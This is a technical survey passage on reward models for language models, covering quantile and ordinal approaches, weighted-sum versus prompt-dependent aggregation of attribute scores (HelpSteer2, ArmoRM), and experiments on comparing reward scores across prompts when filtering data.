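QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench and ArmoRM 90.8. The two models are fairly comparable because they use the same language model and largely the same data, but QRM predicts quantiles for each attribute, while ArmoRM predicts a single score and is trained with squared error. QRM was ahead on Chat-Hard (78.5 against 76.8) and behind on Safety (91.1 against 92.2). Dorka suspects that quantiles handle conflicting ratings better. But QRM also used at most 60,000 ratings per attribute and trained its gating network with different settings, and either could account for a difference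 of 0.4 points.

The quantiles are mainly meant to let developers penalise responses that might be very bad. Dorka replaces the expected reward with the expected value of −exp(−λr), where r is the reward and λ sets the aversion to risk. With λ = 2, a response whose reward is sure to be 0.5 gets −0.37. A response whose reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 gets −0.57, although its expected reward is also 0.5.

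Dorka trained one policy with this objective and one with the ordinary expected reward. The two ended with similar average rewards, but the cautious policy had higher values at the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.25. These measurements came from QRM itself, so they show that the policy learned its objective, but they don't show whether people would find fewer bad responses.

QRM can also hide the disagreement it is meant to keep visible, because it averages the same quantile across attributes. If one attribute is certain to score 0 and another certain to score 1, equal weights give 0.5 at every quantile, so the combined distribution doesn't show the conflict.

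### Predicting whether a grade passes each threshold

Ordinal regression uses only the order of the grades, so it doesn't need to assume equal steps during training. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, use it on a scale from 1 to 4. Their model estimates three probabilities: that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss treats these as three yes-or-no predictions:

loss = −Σ_k [log P(s > k) if the grade is above k, otherwise log(1 − P(s > k))], for k = 1, 2, 3

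Suppose the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30, and the actual grade is 3. The first two predictions should be "yes" and the last "no", so the loss is −(log 0.95 + log 0.80 + log 0.70) = 0.63. To get a single reward, Peng and colleagues add the probabilities to 1, which gives 3.05 here. This sum is the expected grade, as in ordinary regression. Using the model this way brings back the assumption of equal steps, because passing any threshold adds one point.

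WildReward's grades come from real conversations with chatbots. A language model read each user's next message and sorted the reaction into levels from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. After dropping neutral reactions, Peng and colleagues had about 186,000 responses, each with one overall grade rather than separate attribute scores. A head for HelpSteer2's five attributes would need four thresholds per attribute, or 20 outputs.

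One benefit Peng and colleagues report is better calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its scores imply 80% confidence that one response is better. They fitted a curve from score gaps to confidence on half of a test set and checked it on the other half. Confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 2.76 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter WildReward and 8.81 for ArmoRM. WildReward also did better on a test of whether style and length mislead a reward model (69.7% against 55.8%), but worse on RewardBench (86.0 against 90.4).

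These differences can't be attributed to the ordinal loss, because WildReward and ArmoRM use different language models and training data, and Peng and colleagues did not train a squared-error model on their own data for comparison.

Ordinal regression also works on comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses it to predict how strongly one response is preferred to another, based on the difference between their rewards. As in the Bradley–Terry model, only that difference matters, so these rewards, unlike WildReward's, have no fixed position on a grading scale.

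## Combining the attribute scores into one reward

A head with five outputs gives every response five scores, but most uses of a reward model need a single number. Best-of-n sampling has to pick one response, DPO needs a winner and a loser in each pair, and PPO and REINFORCE raise the expected value of one reward. Any sensible rule for combining scores will prefer a response that is better on every attribute, so the choice of rule matters when one response is more correct and the other more coherent, or when the better response is also much longer. A Bradley–Terry model doesn't need this rule because its annotators already weighed these qualities when they chose a response.

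Developers compute the reward as a fixed weighted sum of the attribute scores, as the helpfulness score alone, or as a weighted sum whose weights change with the prompt.

### A fixed weighted sum

A weighted sum multiplies each predicted score ŝ_k by an aggregation weight a_k and adds the results:

R(x, y) = Σ_k a_k · ŝ_k(x, y)

For the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model, Wang and colleagues used

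R = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence

The combined score, called a "goodness score", was used both to choose training pairs for DPO and as the reward in PPO. Complexity and verbosity have a weight of 0, so length does not directly affect the score.

Here is an invented example with two responses to the same prompt:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.2 | 3.0 |
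| Correctness | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Coherence | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Verbosity | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| **Reward from helpfulness alone** | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| **Reward from the HelpSteer2 formula** | 6.235 | 6.290 |
| **The same formula with a verbosity weight of −0.2** | 5.935 | 5.790 |

A scores higher on helpfulness alone, but B scores higher under the HelpSteer2 formula. B gains 0.32 from its higher correctness and loses 0.13 on helpfulness and 0.135 on coherence, which leaves it 0.055 ahead. B is also one point more verbose, so adding a verbosity penalty above 0.055 per point would make A score higher again. The winner changes only because the weights do, since the predicted scores are the same in all three cases.

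Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of responses, but it does affect PPO. PPO subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting policy from the reward, so scaling up the reward makes the penalty relatively weaker. Wang and colleagues therefore standardised the goodness score for PPO by subtracting the mean score of the HelpSteer2 responses and dividing by the standard deviation.

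An attribute's influence on the reward also depends on how much the attribute varies, not just on its weight. The next table shows each weight multiplied by the standard deviation of the annotators' grades for that attribute in HelpSteer2. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, which documents the larger model trained on the same data, recommends weights for users who want a single score, and the table includes those too.

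| Attribute | Standard deviation | Weight, 70B | Weight × deviation, 70B | Weight, 340B | Weight × deviation, 340B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.27 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Correctness | 1.27 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.25 |

In the 70-billion-parameter model, coherence has more than half the weight of correctness but less than a third of its influence, because most responses get nearly the same coherence grade. (Predicted scores vary less than the grades do, so these products are only a rough guide.)

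The two sets of weights differ a lot, even though the models were trained on the same grades. One point of correctness counts as much as 1.2 points of helpfulness in the first set and 2.5 in the second. The second set also rewards complex language and penalises length, neither of which affects the reward in the first. In the example, the 340B weights favour A by 0.232 if both responses are equally complex.

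### Choosing the weights by search

Wang and colleagues chose the HelpSteer2 weights because they best separated the chosen from the rejected responses in RewardBench, and nobody asked the annotators how much each attribute should count. For the five-attribute model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they ran a full grid search over weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With 21 values per attribute, that is about 4.1 million combinations. The search takes little compute because the reward model has to score each response only once.

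The drawback is that RewardBench was also the test. With 4.1 million combinations and only 2,985 comparisons, some combinations will do well partly by luck, so the winner's score overstates how well it would do on new comparisons. Ahrabian and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by searching on the validation pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference, separately for each of their models. They kept the weights that ranked the most pairs correctly:

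a* = argmax_a Σ 1[R(x, y_c) > R(x, y_r)]

The term in the sum is 1 when the chosen response y_c gets the higher reward and 0 otherwise. The search doesn't use the benchmark, but the validation set has only 352 pairs. At an accuracy of around 80%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so there are too few pairs to distinguish weightings of similar quality.

Strong correlation between attributes makes the problem worse. A comparison can help set the balance between helpfulness and correctness only if one response is more helpful and the other more correct. When the same response is better on both, every pair of positive weights ranks it higher. In HelpSteer2 the two grades have a correlation of 0.943, so informative comparisons are rare. If the two weights were estimated by ordinary regression, this correlation would make the standard errors about three times as large as with uncorrelated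 attributes.

The overlap also means that quite different weights produce nearly the same reward. In the helpfulness and correctness part of the HelpSteer2 formula, the weights are 0.65 and 0.8. If all the weight moves to helpfulness, so that they become 1.45 and 0, the old and new rewards calculated from the annotators' grades have a correlation of 0.98. The difference between the 70B and 340B weights is therefore weak evidence that the two models need different trade-offs, and a high weight on correctness doesn't show that correctness matters more to people than helpfulness.

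Poorly determined weights do little harm as long as the responses resemble those in the data. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy may learn to raise one attribute without the other. The weights matter for such responses, and the data used to search for the weights contained few of them.

### Using helpfulness alone

HelpSteer2's annotation guidelines describe helpfulness as the "overall quality rating", so the data already contains a combined score. An annotator can weigh the attributes differently for each request, ignoring length in one case and marking a response down heavily for it in another. A model that predicts helpfulness can learn these judgements without anyone choosing weights.

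One way to get a single reward is to train on all five attributes and use only the helpfulness score. The 340-billion-parameter model scored 1.0 point lower on RewardBench this way than with a weighted sum of the attributes. However, the developers picked the weights for their RewardBench results, so the weighted sum would probably have scored somewhat higher even if the other four attributes carried no useful information.

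The other way is to train on helpfulness only. Wang and colleagues compared this with five-attribute training on the same 70-billion-parameter base model:

| Training target | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attributes, searched weights | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The five-attribute model scored 0.6 points lower than the single-target model, even though the team had fitted its weights to RewardBench. The grid included a combination that gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and everything else 0, so the weighted sum can do no worse on RewardBench than the same model's helpfulness output. The deficit must therefore come from the training runs, not from bad weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that the five objectives might conflict, and they point out that a single target also removes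 the need for a weighted sum.

The deficit is too small to show that the extra attributes do harm. The largest gap is in Chat, where 2.2 points correspond to about eight comparisons. The two models also used different learning rates, and the team reported each model's best RewardBench score among several checkpoints. In this comparison, four additional grades per response did not measurably improve ranking, despite a search that favoured them.

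If the reward uses helpfulness alone, a developer who finds that it favours long answers can't correct this by changing a weight, and the score doesn't show why a response did badly. Annotators' helpfulness grades are also coarse, so using them directly produces many ties. When Wang and colleagues built DPO pairs from HelpSteer2, they took the more helpful response as the winner and discarded ties, which removed about 29% of the training set and left 7,221 pairs. Other attributes could have broken some of those ties. A trained reward model largely avoids this problem because its predictions are decimals, which almost never tie.

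### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang and colleagues (a different team from Nvidia's) argue that fixed weights are too rigid because they treat every request alike. In their view, safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer, and very little when it asks for help with a mathematics problem. Their model, ArmoRM, therefore predicts a wide range of attributes and uses a gating network to set their weights for each prompt.

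#### Nineteen scores from a linear layer

The 19 attributes, which the developers call objectives, come from these datasets:

| Dataset | Objectives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 35,000 |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | 240,000 |
| BeaverTails | Safe or unsafe | 30,000 |
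| CodeUltraFeedback | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability | 50,000 |
| Prometheus | One overall score | 200,000 |
| Argilla-Capybara | Overall quality | 15,000 |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | One score from a judge | 13,000 |

An eighth dataset, with 2,400 mathematics examples, adds ratings to UltraFeedback's instruction-following objective. Wang and colleagues linearly rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1, with "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. They kept similar objectives separate and left missing ratings out of the loss, as in Nvidia's pooled training.

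The underlying language model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that four of ArmoRM's five developers and others had already trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model. Wang and colleagues froze it, stored its vector for each response, and fitted a linear layer to predict the 19 ratings from these vectors, using ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

#### Removing the correlation with verbosity

Most of the 19 scores tend to rise with verbosity. The gating network can only produce weights of zero or more, so it couldn't cancel this tendency by giving verbosity a negative weight. ArmoRM instead corrects each score r_i before combining them:

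r′_i = r_i − λ_i · r_verbose

Here r_verbose is the predicted HelpSteer verbosity score. The developers chose each λ_i so that the corrected score has zero Spearman correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Spearman correlation compares the order of the values, not their sizes.

Suppose λ is 0.4 for truthfulness. A long response scores 0.70 for truthfulness and 0.50 for verbosity, and a short one scores 0.65 and 0.30. Their corrected truthfulness scores are 0.50 and 0.53, so the short response now scores higher.

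The correction removes the correlation with length on average over one dataset. On other kinds of prompts, some correlation may remain, or the penalty may be too strong. The correction also penalizes padding and useful detail alike. If longer answers in UltraFeedback were more complete, it removes the reward for that completeness too.

#### The gating network

The gating network reads the vector of the prompt's last token. This costs almost nothing extra, because the model computes that vector anyway on its way to the response. The network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and its output passes through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into non-negative weights that add up to 1. With g_i(x) as the weight of objective i for prompt x, the final reward is

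R(x, y) = Σ_i g_i(x) · r′_i(x, y)

Each corrected score includes a deduction for verbosity, so verbosity's overall weight can be negative. In an example from ArmoRM's online documentation, where the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", the final weight on verbosity is about −0.109, the second largest of the 19 weights in absolute value.

No dataset contains correct weights for the network to imitate, so Wang and colleagues trained it on comparisons. They kept the language model and the linear layer frozen and adjusted only the gating network, using the Bradley–Terry loss:

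loss = −log σ(β · (R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r)))

The multiplier β is needed because the rewards are averages of numbers mostly between 0 and 1, so the gaps between them are small. β started at 100 and was adjusted during training. At 100, a gap of 0.01 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The comparisons included about a million pairs from ten datasets. Some pairs, such as those from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, were converted from ratings, while others, such as those from HH-RLHF, are direct preferences.

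ArmoRM's 19 scores are predictions of ratings, but its final reward also depends on comparisons, which were used to train both the Bradley–Terry model that supplies the vectors and the gating network that sets the weights. Unlike a predicted helpfulness of 3, the final reward doesn't correspond to a value on any annotator's scale.

#### How much each part contributes

Wang and colleagues tested the gating network against fixed weights. They learned the fixed weights from the same comparisons and applied the same verbosity correction, so the two versions differ only in whether the weights can change with the prompt. The table also includes the Bradley–Terry model that ArmoRM builds on. The overall scores include the older test sets, so ArmoRM scores 89.0 here instead of 90.8.

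| Model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry starting model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 |
| ArmoRM with fixed weights | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 | 84.9 |
| ArmoRM with gating network | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 |

Predicting 19 ratings and adding them up with fixed weights improves on the starting model by 1.3 points overall but lowers the Chat-Hard score. ArmoRM's gating network, which varies the weights with the prompt, adds another 4.1 points, mostly from Chat-Hard and Reasoning. This is about three quarters of ArmoRM's total gain.

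This is the best evidence here for prompt-dependent weights, but it doesn't show how much the ratings themselves contribute. The gating network has millions of parameters and the fixed version has 19 weights, so the network can learn far more from a million comparisons. Wang and colleagues did not train the original Bradley–Terry model further on the same comparisons, so part of the 5.4-point gain could come from the additional preference data rather than from splitting the reward into attributes. They also tested only one model size and one benchmark.

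### What a weighted sum cannot express

In any weighted sum, attributes trade off at a constant rate. Under the HelpSteer2 formula, gaining 1.23 points of helpfulness offsets losing one point of correctness, whether correctness falls from 4 to 3 or from 2 to 1. Many people would not consider that gain enough to make up for the drop from 2 to 1.

A minimum standard is impossible to write this way. Suppose a developer wants any response with correctness below 3 to lose to any response that reaches 3, and wants the more helpful response to win when both reach it. Consider two cases:

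- A response with helpfulness 4 and correctness 2.9 must lose to one with helpfulness 2 and correctness 3. This requires the weight on correctness to be more than 20 times the weight on helpfulness.
- A response with helpfulness 3 and correctness 3 must beat one with helpfulness 2 and correctness 4. This requires the weight on helpfulness to be larger than the weight on correctness.

No positive weights satisfy both. A non-linear rule can come close, for example

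R = helpfulness − K · max(0, 3 − correctness)

This subtracts K points of reward for each point that correctness falls below 3, and nothing at 3 or above. A large K enforces the standard strictly but also magnifies prediction errors. With K = 10, a response whose true correctness is 3 loses 2 points of reward if the model predicts 2.8.

Weighted sums can also pass over balanced responses. Suppose three responses score (4, 2.1), (3, 3) and (2.1, 4) on helpfulness and safety. The two lopsided responses average (3.05, 3.05), which is higher than (3, 3) on both attributes, so at least one of them has a higher weighted sum than the balanced response for any positive weights. Using each response's lower score as its reward selects the balanced response instead.

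A weight on verbosity always favours either shorter or longer responses, depending on its sign, but the best length is usually in between. Penalising the distance from a target verbosity level would work better, though the right target varies with the request.

ArmoRM's gating network solves only part of this problem. It can make safety count more for a dangerous prompt, but its weights depend only on the prompt, so the same constant trade-offs apply to every response to that prompt. It can't raise the weight on correctness when a particular answer contains a serious error. A model trained on helpfulness alone doesn't have this restriction. If annotators give very low helpfulness grades to answers with serious errors, the model can learn that pattern directly from the text.

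### Normalising scores and allowing for uncertain weights

When attributes vary by different amounts, it is natural to standardise each one before adding them up. If the means and standard deviations come from a fixed dataset, the result is still a weighted sum, because dividing an attribute by its standard deviation has the same effect on the ranking as dividing its weight by that number. Standardising makes the weights easier to interpret, but the sum still can't express a minimum standard or any other non-linear rule. Rescaling to a common range, as in ArmoRM, does less to even out the variation, because two attributes can share a range from 0 to 1 while one of them hardly varies.

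Standardising within the responses to one prompt is a bigger change, because the effective weights then differ between prompts. If a prompt's responses differ by 2 points in helpfulness but only 0.1 in coherence, standardising gives both attributes the same spread. The 0.1 difference in coherence, which may be only prediction error, can then count as much as the 2-point difference in helpfulness.

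Another approach is designed for cases where the right weights are unknown or differ between people. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) train a policy to do well even if preferences in deployment differ from those in the training data. Their method minimises the loss under the worst data distribution within a set distance of the training data. They tested it on several tasks, including one with ArmoRM's objectives, and it outperformed earlier methods on mixtures of preferences that were not in the training data. The robustness comes from how the policy is trained, so the method can be combined with a reward model that still uses a weighted sum.

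Sahu and Wells also describe an earlier max-min approach, which learns several reward models for people with different preferences and trains the policy to raise the lowest reward. In the example with responses A and B, suppose one group of users follows the HelpSteer2 formula and another also subtracts 0.2 per point of verbosity. A's lower reward is 5.935 and B's is 5.790, so the max-min rule chooses A. But the extra subtraction makes the second group's reward lower for every response with a positive verbosity score, so that reward would determine nearly every choice. A max-min rule therefore needs rewards on a common scale for the comparison between groups to be meaningful.

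## Comparing scores across different prompts

Best-of-n sampling and RewardBench only compare responses to the same prompt, but filtering a training set means comparing responses to different prompts. A developer who keeps the best 30% of a large collection, or every response with a predicted helpfulness of at least 3, is comparing, for example, answers about tax law with poems. The filtering works only if a score means the same thing for both.

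A prompt offset is an amount added to the reward of every response to a prompt. Suppose a reward model gives every answer about tax law 5 extra points. It still picks the best answer to each tax question, so comparing answers to the same prompt won't reveal the problem. But if the scores are used to filter a training set across prompts, the remaining data will be mostly about tax law.

### What each loss does to the offset

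Write c(x) for the offset of prompt x, and r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x) for the reward with the offset added. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the gap between the two rewards, and the offset cancels from it:

r′(x, y_c) − r′(x, y_r) = [r(x, y_c) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_r) + c(x)] = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

So r and r′ have the same loss on every comparison, whatever the function c is. Many reward models therefore fit the data equally well, even though they can rank responses to different prompts in very different orders. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because each one is still between two responses to the same prompt.

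Squared error does determine the offset. Take n responses to one prompt, with predicted rewards r_i, ratings h_i and errors e_i = r_i − h_i, and write a bar for the average over the n responses. Each error is the average error ē plus a deviation from it. Squaring and averaging gives

(1/n) Σ e_i² = (1/n) Σ (e_i − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

because the cross terms add up to zero. The first part measures errors in the differences between responses to this prompt. An offset shifts all the errors equally, so it doesn't change this part. The second part is the squared gap between the mean reward and the mean rating. An offset c turns it into (r̄ + c − h̄)², which is smallest when the mean reward equals the mean rating.

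Here is an example with two responses to one prompt, which annotators rated 4 and 2:

| Predicted rewards | Within-prompt part | Squared gap between means | Squared error | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.127 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.127 |
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 |

Suppose two responses to the same prompt are labelled 4 and 2. Predicting 3 and 1 gets the difference between them right but scores both a point too low. The regression loss penalises this, while the Bradley–Terry loss is the same as for a perfect prediction. Predicting 3 for both responses gets the mean right but the difference wrong, and both losses penalise that.

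*HelpSteer2* argues that undetermined offsets also make it harder to train a policy. Their effect depends on the algorithm. In REINFORCE, subtracting the average reward of the same prompt's responses removes the offset exactly. In PPO, the value network has to learn the offsets and can get them wrong, while filtering doesn't correct for them at all.

### The case for an absolute scale

*HelpSteer2* claims that a response scoring 4 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another if the scores come from a regression model, but not necessarily if they come from a Bradley–Terry model.

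In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues recommend regression models as the most suitable kind for filtering fine-tuning data, because developers can filter either by an absolute threshold or by relative score, such as keeping the best of ten responses to each prompt. They say that Bradley–Terry models allow only relative filtering. If all ten responses are bad, relative filtering still keeps one, while a threshold can reject them all.

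Wang and colleagues also describe the regression scores as well calibrated. Predictions typically fall between 0 and 4, and the annotation guidelines define each level, so a 3 means "mostly helpful". The rewards of their best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on the responses in RewardBench. That model started as a helpfulness regression model, so the later training on comparisons moved its scores off the 0-to-4 scale. A reward of −15 was equally likely to belong to a chosen or a rejected response, and they conclude that a single reward doesn't show whether a response is good.

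The range and the −15 are weaker evidence than the argument about offsets. Any set of scores can be mapped into the range from 0 to 4 without changing their order, even between responses to different prompts. Even a perfect absolute scale would probably have a score at which chosen and rejected responses are equally common, because the rejected answer to an easy question can be better than the chosen answer to a hard one.

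The argument about offsets has limits too. Squared error ties the mean reward to the mean rating only for the prompts in the training data, and the model has to generalise to new ones. The scores are also comparable across prompts only if the ratings are. If annotators grade responses to some kinds of prompt more leniently, a regression model learns to do the same.

### A direct test of selection across prompts

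*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tests the claim by pooling the responses to many prompts, keeping the 30% with the highest rewards, and averaging the human helpfulness ratings of those responses. It reports within-prompt accuracy separately.

They trained models in three ways that differ only in how the loss treats the prompt means:

- **Correct means:** the ordinary squared error, with both of its parts.
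- **Permuted means:** the same loss, but each prompt's target mean comes from a different prompt, assigned at random.
- **No means:** only the within-prompt part, so the offset is undetermined, as in Bradley–Terry training.

Permuting the mean ratings across prompts tests whether adding a second term to the loss helps regardless of its content. The mean rating of a randomly assigned prompt gives no useful information about the current prompt, so this term mostly trains the model to give every prompt the same average reward.

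Modrzejewski and Radzikowski started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each version with five random seeds on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, each with four graded responses. They kept the data, the number of updates and the other settings the same across the three versions. The test pool had 4,492 responses to 1,123 other HelpSteer prompts.

| Training | Mean rating of selected responses, 1.7B | Within-prompt accuracy, 1.7B | Mean rating of selected responses, 0.6B | Within-prompt accuracy, 0.6B |
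|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Permuted means | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| No means | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with correct means selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model without means (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), and the difference was positive for all five seeds. Random selection gives a mean rating of 2.850, and selecting by the human ratings gives 3.808. The model without means achieved 39% of the possible improvement over random selection, and the model with correct means achieved 52%.

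At both sizes, the model without means was slightly more accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt, so a developer who used a test like RewardBench to choose between the two models would pick the one that is worse at filtering.

### Bradley–Terry training in the same test

The comparison with Bradley–Terry training comes from a separate experiment. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the same Qwen3 models on 6,667 pairs of HelpSteer2 responses and tested them on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. They tuned the settings of the ordinary regression and Bradley–Terry models separately, with 24 trials each, and reused the regression settings for the versions with permuted means and no means. Random selection gives 2.83 here. The results for 1.7 billion parameters were:

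| Training | Mean rating of selected responses | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, correct means | 3.222 | 68.1% |
| Squared error, permuted means | 3.144 | 66.4% |
| Squared error, no means | 3.162 | 65.0% |
| Squared error, 1 for chosen and 0 for rejected | 3.054 | 62.9% |
| Bradley–Terry | 3.042 | 66.8% |
| Bradley–Terry with grade differences | 3.072 | 66.8% |

The model trained with ordinary regression selected responses rated 0.180 points higher than those selected by the Bradley–Terry model, with a 95% interval from 0.124 to 0.244. Almost all of this advantage came from comparing responses to different prompts. When the models picked the best of the four responses to each prompt, the difference was 0.016 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

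But adding the correct means accounts for only 0.060 of the 0.180 points. The squared-error model without means also has an undetermined offset, yet it beat Bradley–Terry training by 0.120 points. Even the 0.060 doesn't come only from better comparisons between prompts, because the model with correct means also ranked responses to the same prompt more accurately in this experiment.

The source of the 0.120 points is unclear. Grades contain more information than which response won, but a Bradley–Terry variant that also used the difference in helpfulness grades gained only 0.030 points over the plain version. The squared-error and Bradley–Terry models also differed in learning rate and number of passes through the data.

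Fixing the offset is not enough to improve selection much. The model trained on 1 for chosen and 0 for rejected responses has a fixed offset, because its loss pulls the mean reward of every pair towards 0.5, but it selected responses hardly better than a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The benefit depends on whether the mean reflects the quality of the pair. For example, the difference in ratings is zero both for two responses rated 4 and for two rated 1, and only the mean shows that the first pair is much better.

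These are small models trained on few examples. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not run a matched comparison at 8 or 70 billion parameters, the typical sizes of the reward models developers use.

### How much the ratings vary between prompts

If a regression model learns its scale from the ratings, it matters whether the ratings differ between prompts in the first place. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of the variance that lies between prompts. A share of 0 means that two responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and a share of 1 means that all responses to a prompt get the same rating. In the training data, the shares were:

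| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Correctness | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Coherence | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Complexity | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Verbosity | 0.46 | 0.00 |

In HelpSteer2, the dataset behind the 2024 claim, the prompt predicts almost nothing about how helpful its responses will be. The helpfulness scores of two responses to the same prompt have a slightly negative correlation (−0.08).

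One possible reason is that HelpSteer2's annotators, who graded a prompt's two responses in sequence, spread the grades apart. A model trained on those grades would then give scores that partly reflect how a response compares with others to the same prompt. Another possible reason is that HelpSteer's responses all come from one model, which probably does well on some prompts and badly on others, while each HelpSteer2 pair mixes two sources. The data can't separate these explanations.

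Mean ratings can still be useful for training when the share is low. The two responses to a HelpSteer2 prompt can both be good or both be bad, and their mean shows which. But the ratings show no consistent tendency for some prompts to have better responses than others.

Complexity is the exception in both datasets, since about two thirds of its variance lies between prompts. This makes sense because an answer about quantum mechanics will usually use more advanced language than an answer about boiling an egg. A threshold on predicted complexity would therefore mostly select technical prompts, not responses that are unusually complex for their prompt. A positive weight on complexity in a combined reward, such as the one recommended for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model, has a limited effect within one prompt, but it favours answers to technical questions when the reward is used to filter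 a whole dataset.

### Released models of both kinds

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three were trained on comparisons and three on ratings. For the models trained on ratings, they used the predicted helpfulness score. In the table, "centring" means subtracting a prompt's average reward, which they estimated from twelve extra responses by two small language models. The selection results are for the 378 HelpSteer prompts.

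| Model | Trained on | Between-prompt share of rewards, HelpSteer2 | Mean rating of selected responses | Change after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 0.53 | 3.27 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 0.45 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 0.64 | 3.20 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 0.51 | 3.33 | −0.13 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 0.34 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
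| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 0.57 | 3.30 | −0.07 |

All six models' rewards vary strongly between HelpSteer2 prompts, although the human helpfulness ratings for the same responses don't. Training on ratings did not reliably prevent this, since two of the three models trained on ratings have between-prompt shares above 0.5. In the matched experiment with HelpSteer2 pairs, regression lowered the share from 0.54 to 0.33 at 1.7 billion parameters, but 0.33 is still far above the human value.

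Some of this variation is clearly a bias. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts by length, all six models gave lower rewards to responses in the half with longer prompts, though human ratings hardly differed between the halves. The gap in rewards was 0.31 to 0.39 standard deviations for the three models trained on ratings and 0.17 to 0.25 for the three trained on comparisons, so regression did not prevent the bias here.

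Other differences in average reward between prompts are useful. Centring, which removes these differences without changing the ranking of any prompt's responses, made selection worse for all six models. It would have improved selection if the differences were only noise. For the first Skywork model, centring replaced half of the selected responses, and the mean rating of that half fell from 3.31 to 2.65. Selection worsened most for the two Skywork models, both trained on comparisons, so their raw rewards must contain a good deal of information about which prompts have better responses.

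The models trained on comparisons also select nearly as well using raw rewards as the models trained on ratings, with averages of 3.24 and 3.30 respectively. The small gap doesn't clearly favour regression, because ArmoRM and DPA-Mistral had HelpSteer ratings in their training data. ArmoRM also builds on a Bradley–Terry model, so the two groups are not cleanly separate.

The Bradley–Terry loss allows an arbitrary offset to each prompt's scores but doesn't encourage one. The same network scores every prompt, and the features it learns to reward, such as accuracy and completeness, probably raise the reward on all of them. The 2024 advice that Bradley–Terry models can only filter by relative score is therefore too strong as a description of how trained models behave, although nothing in their training guarantees a common scale.

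Better comparisons between prompts could still bring large gains. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated how well each of the six models could do if it kept its ranking within every prompt but took the ideal number of responses from each. The mean rating of the selected responses would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfect rankings within prompts would then add only another 0.035 to 0.055. Both figures overstate what is achievable, because the calculation uses the human ratings and so benefits from their random errors, but the first gain is much larger than the second. They tried several ways to capture some of the first gain by adjusting the rewards afterwards, and none clearly improved on the raw rewards.

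### Thresholds on a new dataset

An absolute scale should let a developer choose a threshold once and use it everywhere. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds for six models so that each kept 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the models. The three models trained on ratings were the furthest from 30%, at 54% to 60%. The sixth model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was trained on comparisons and kept 32% to 33%.

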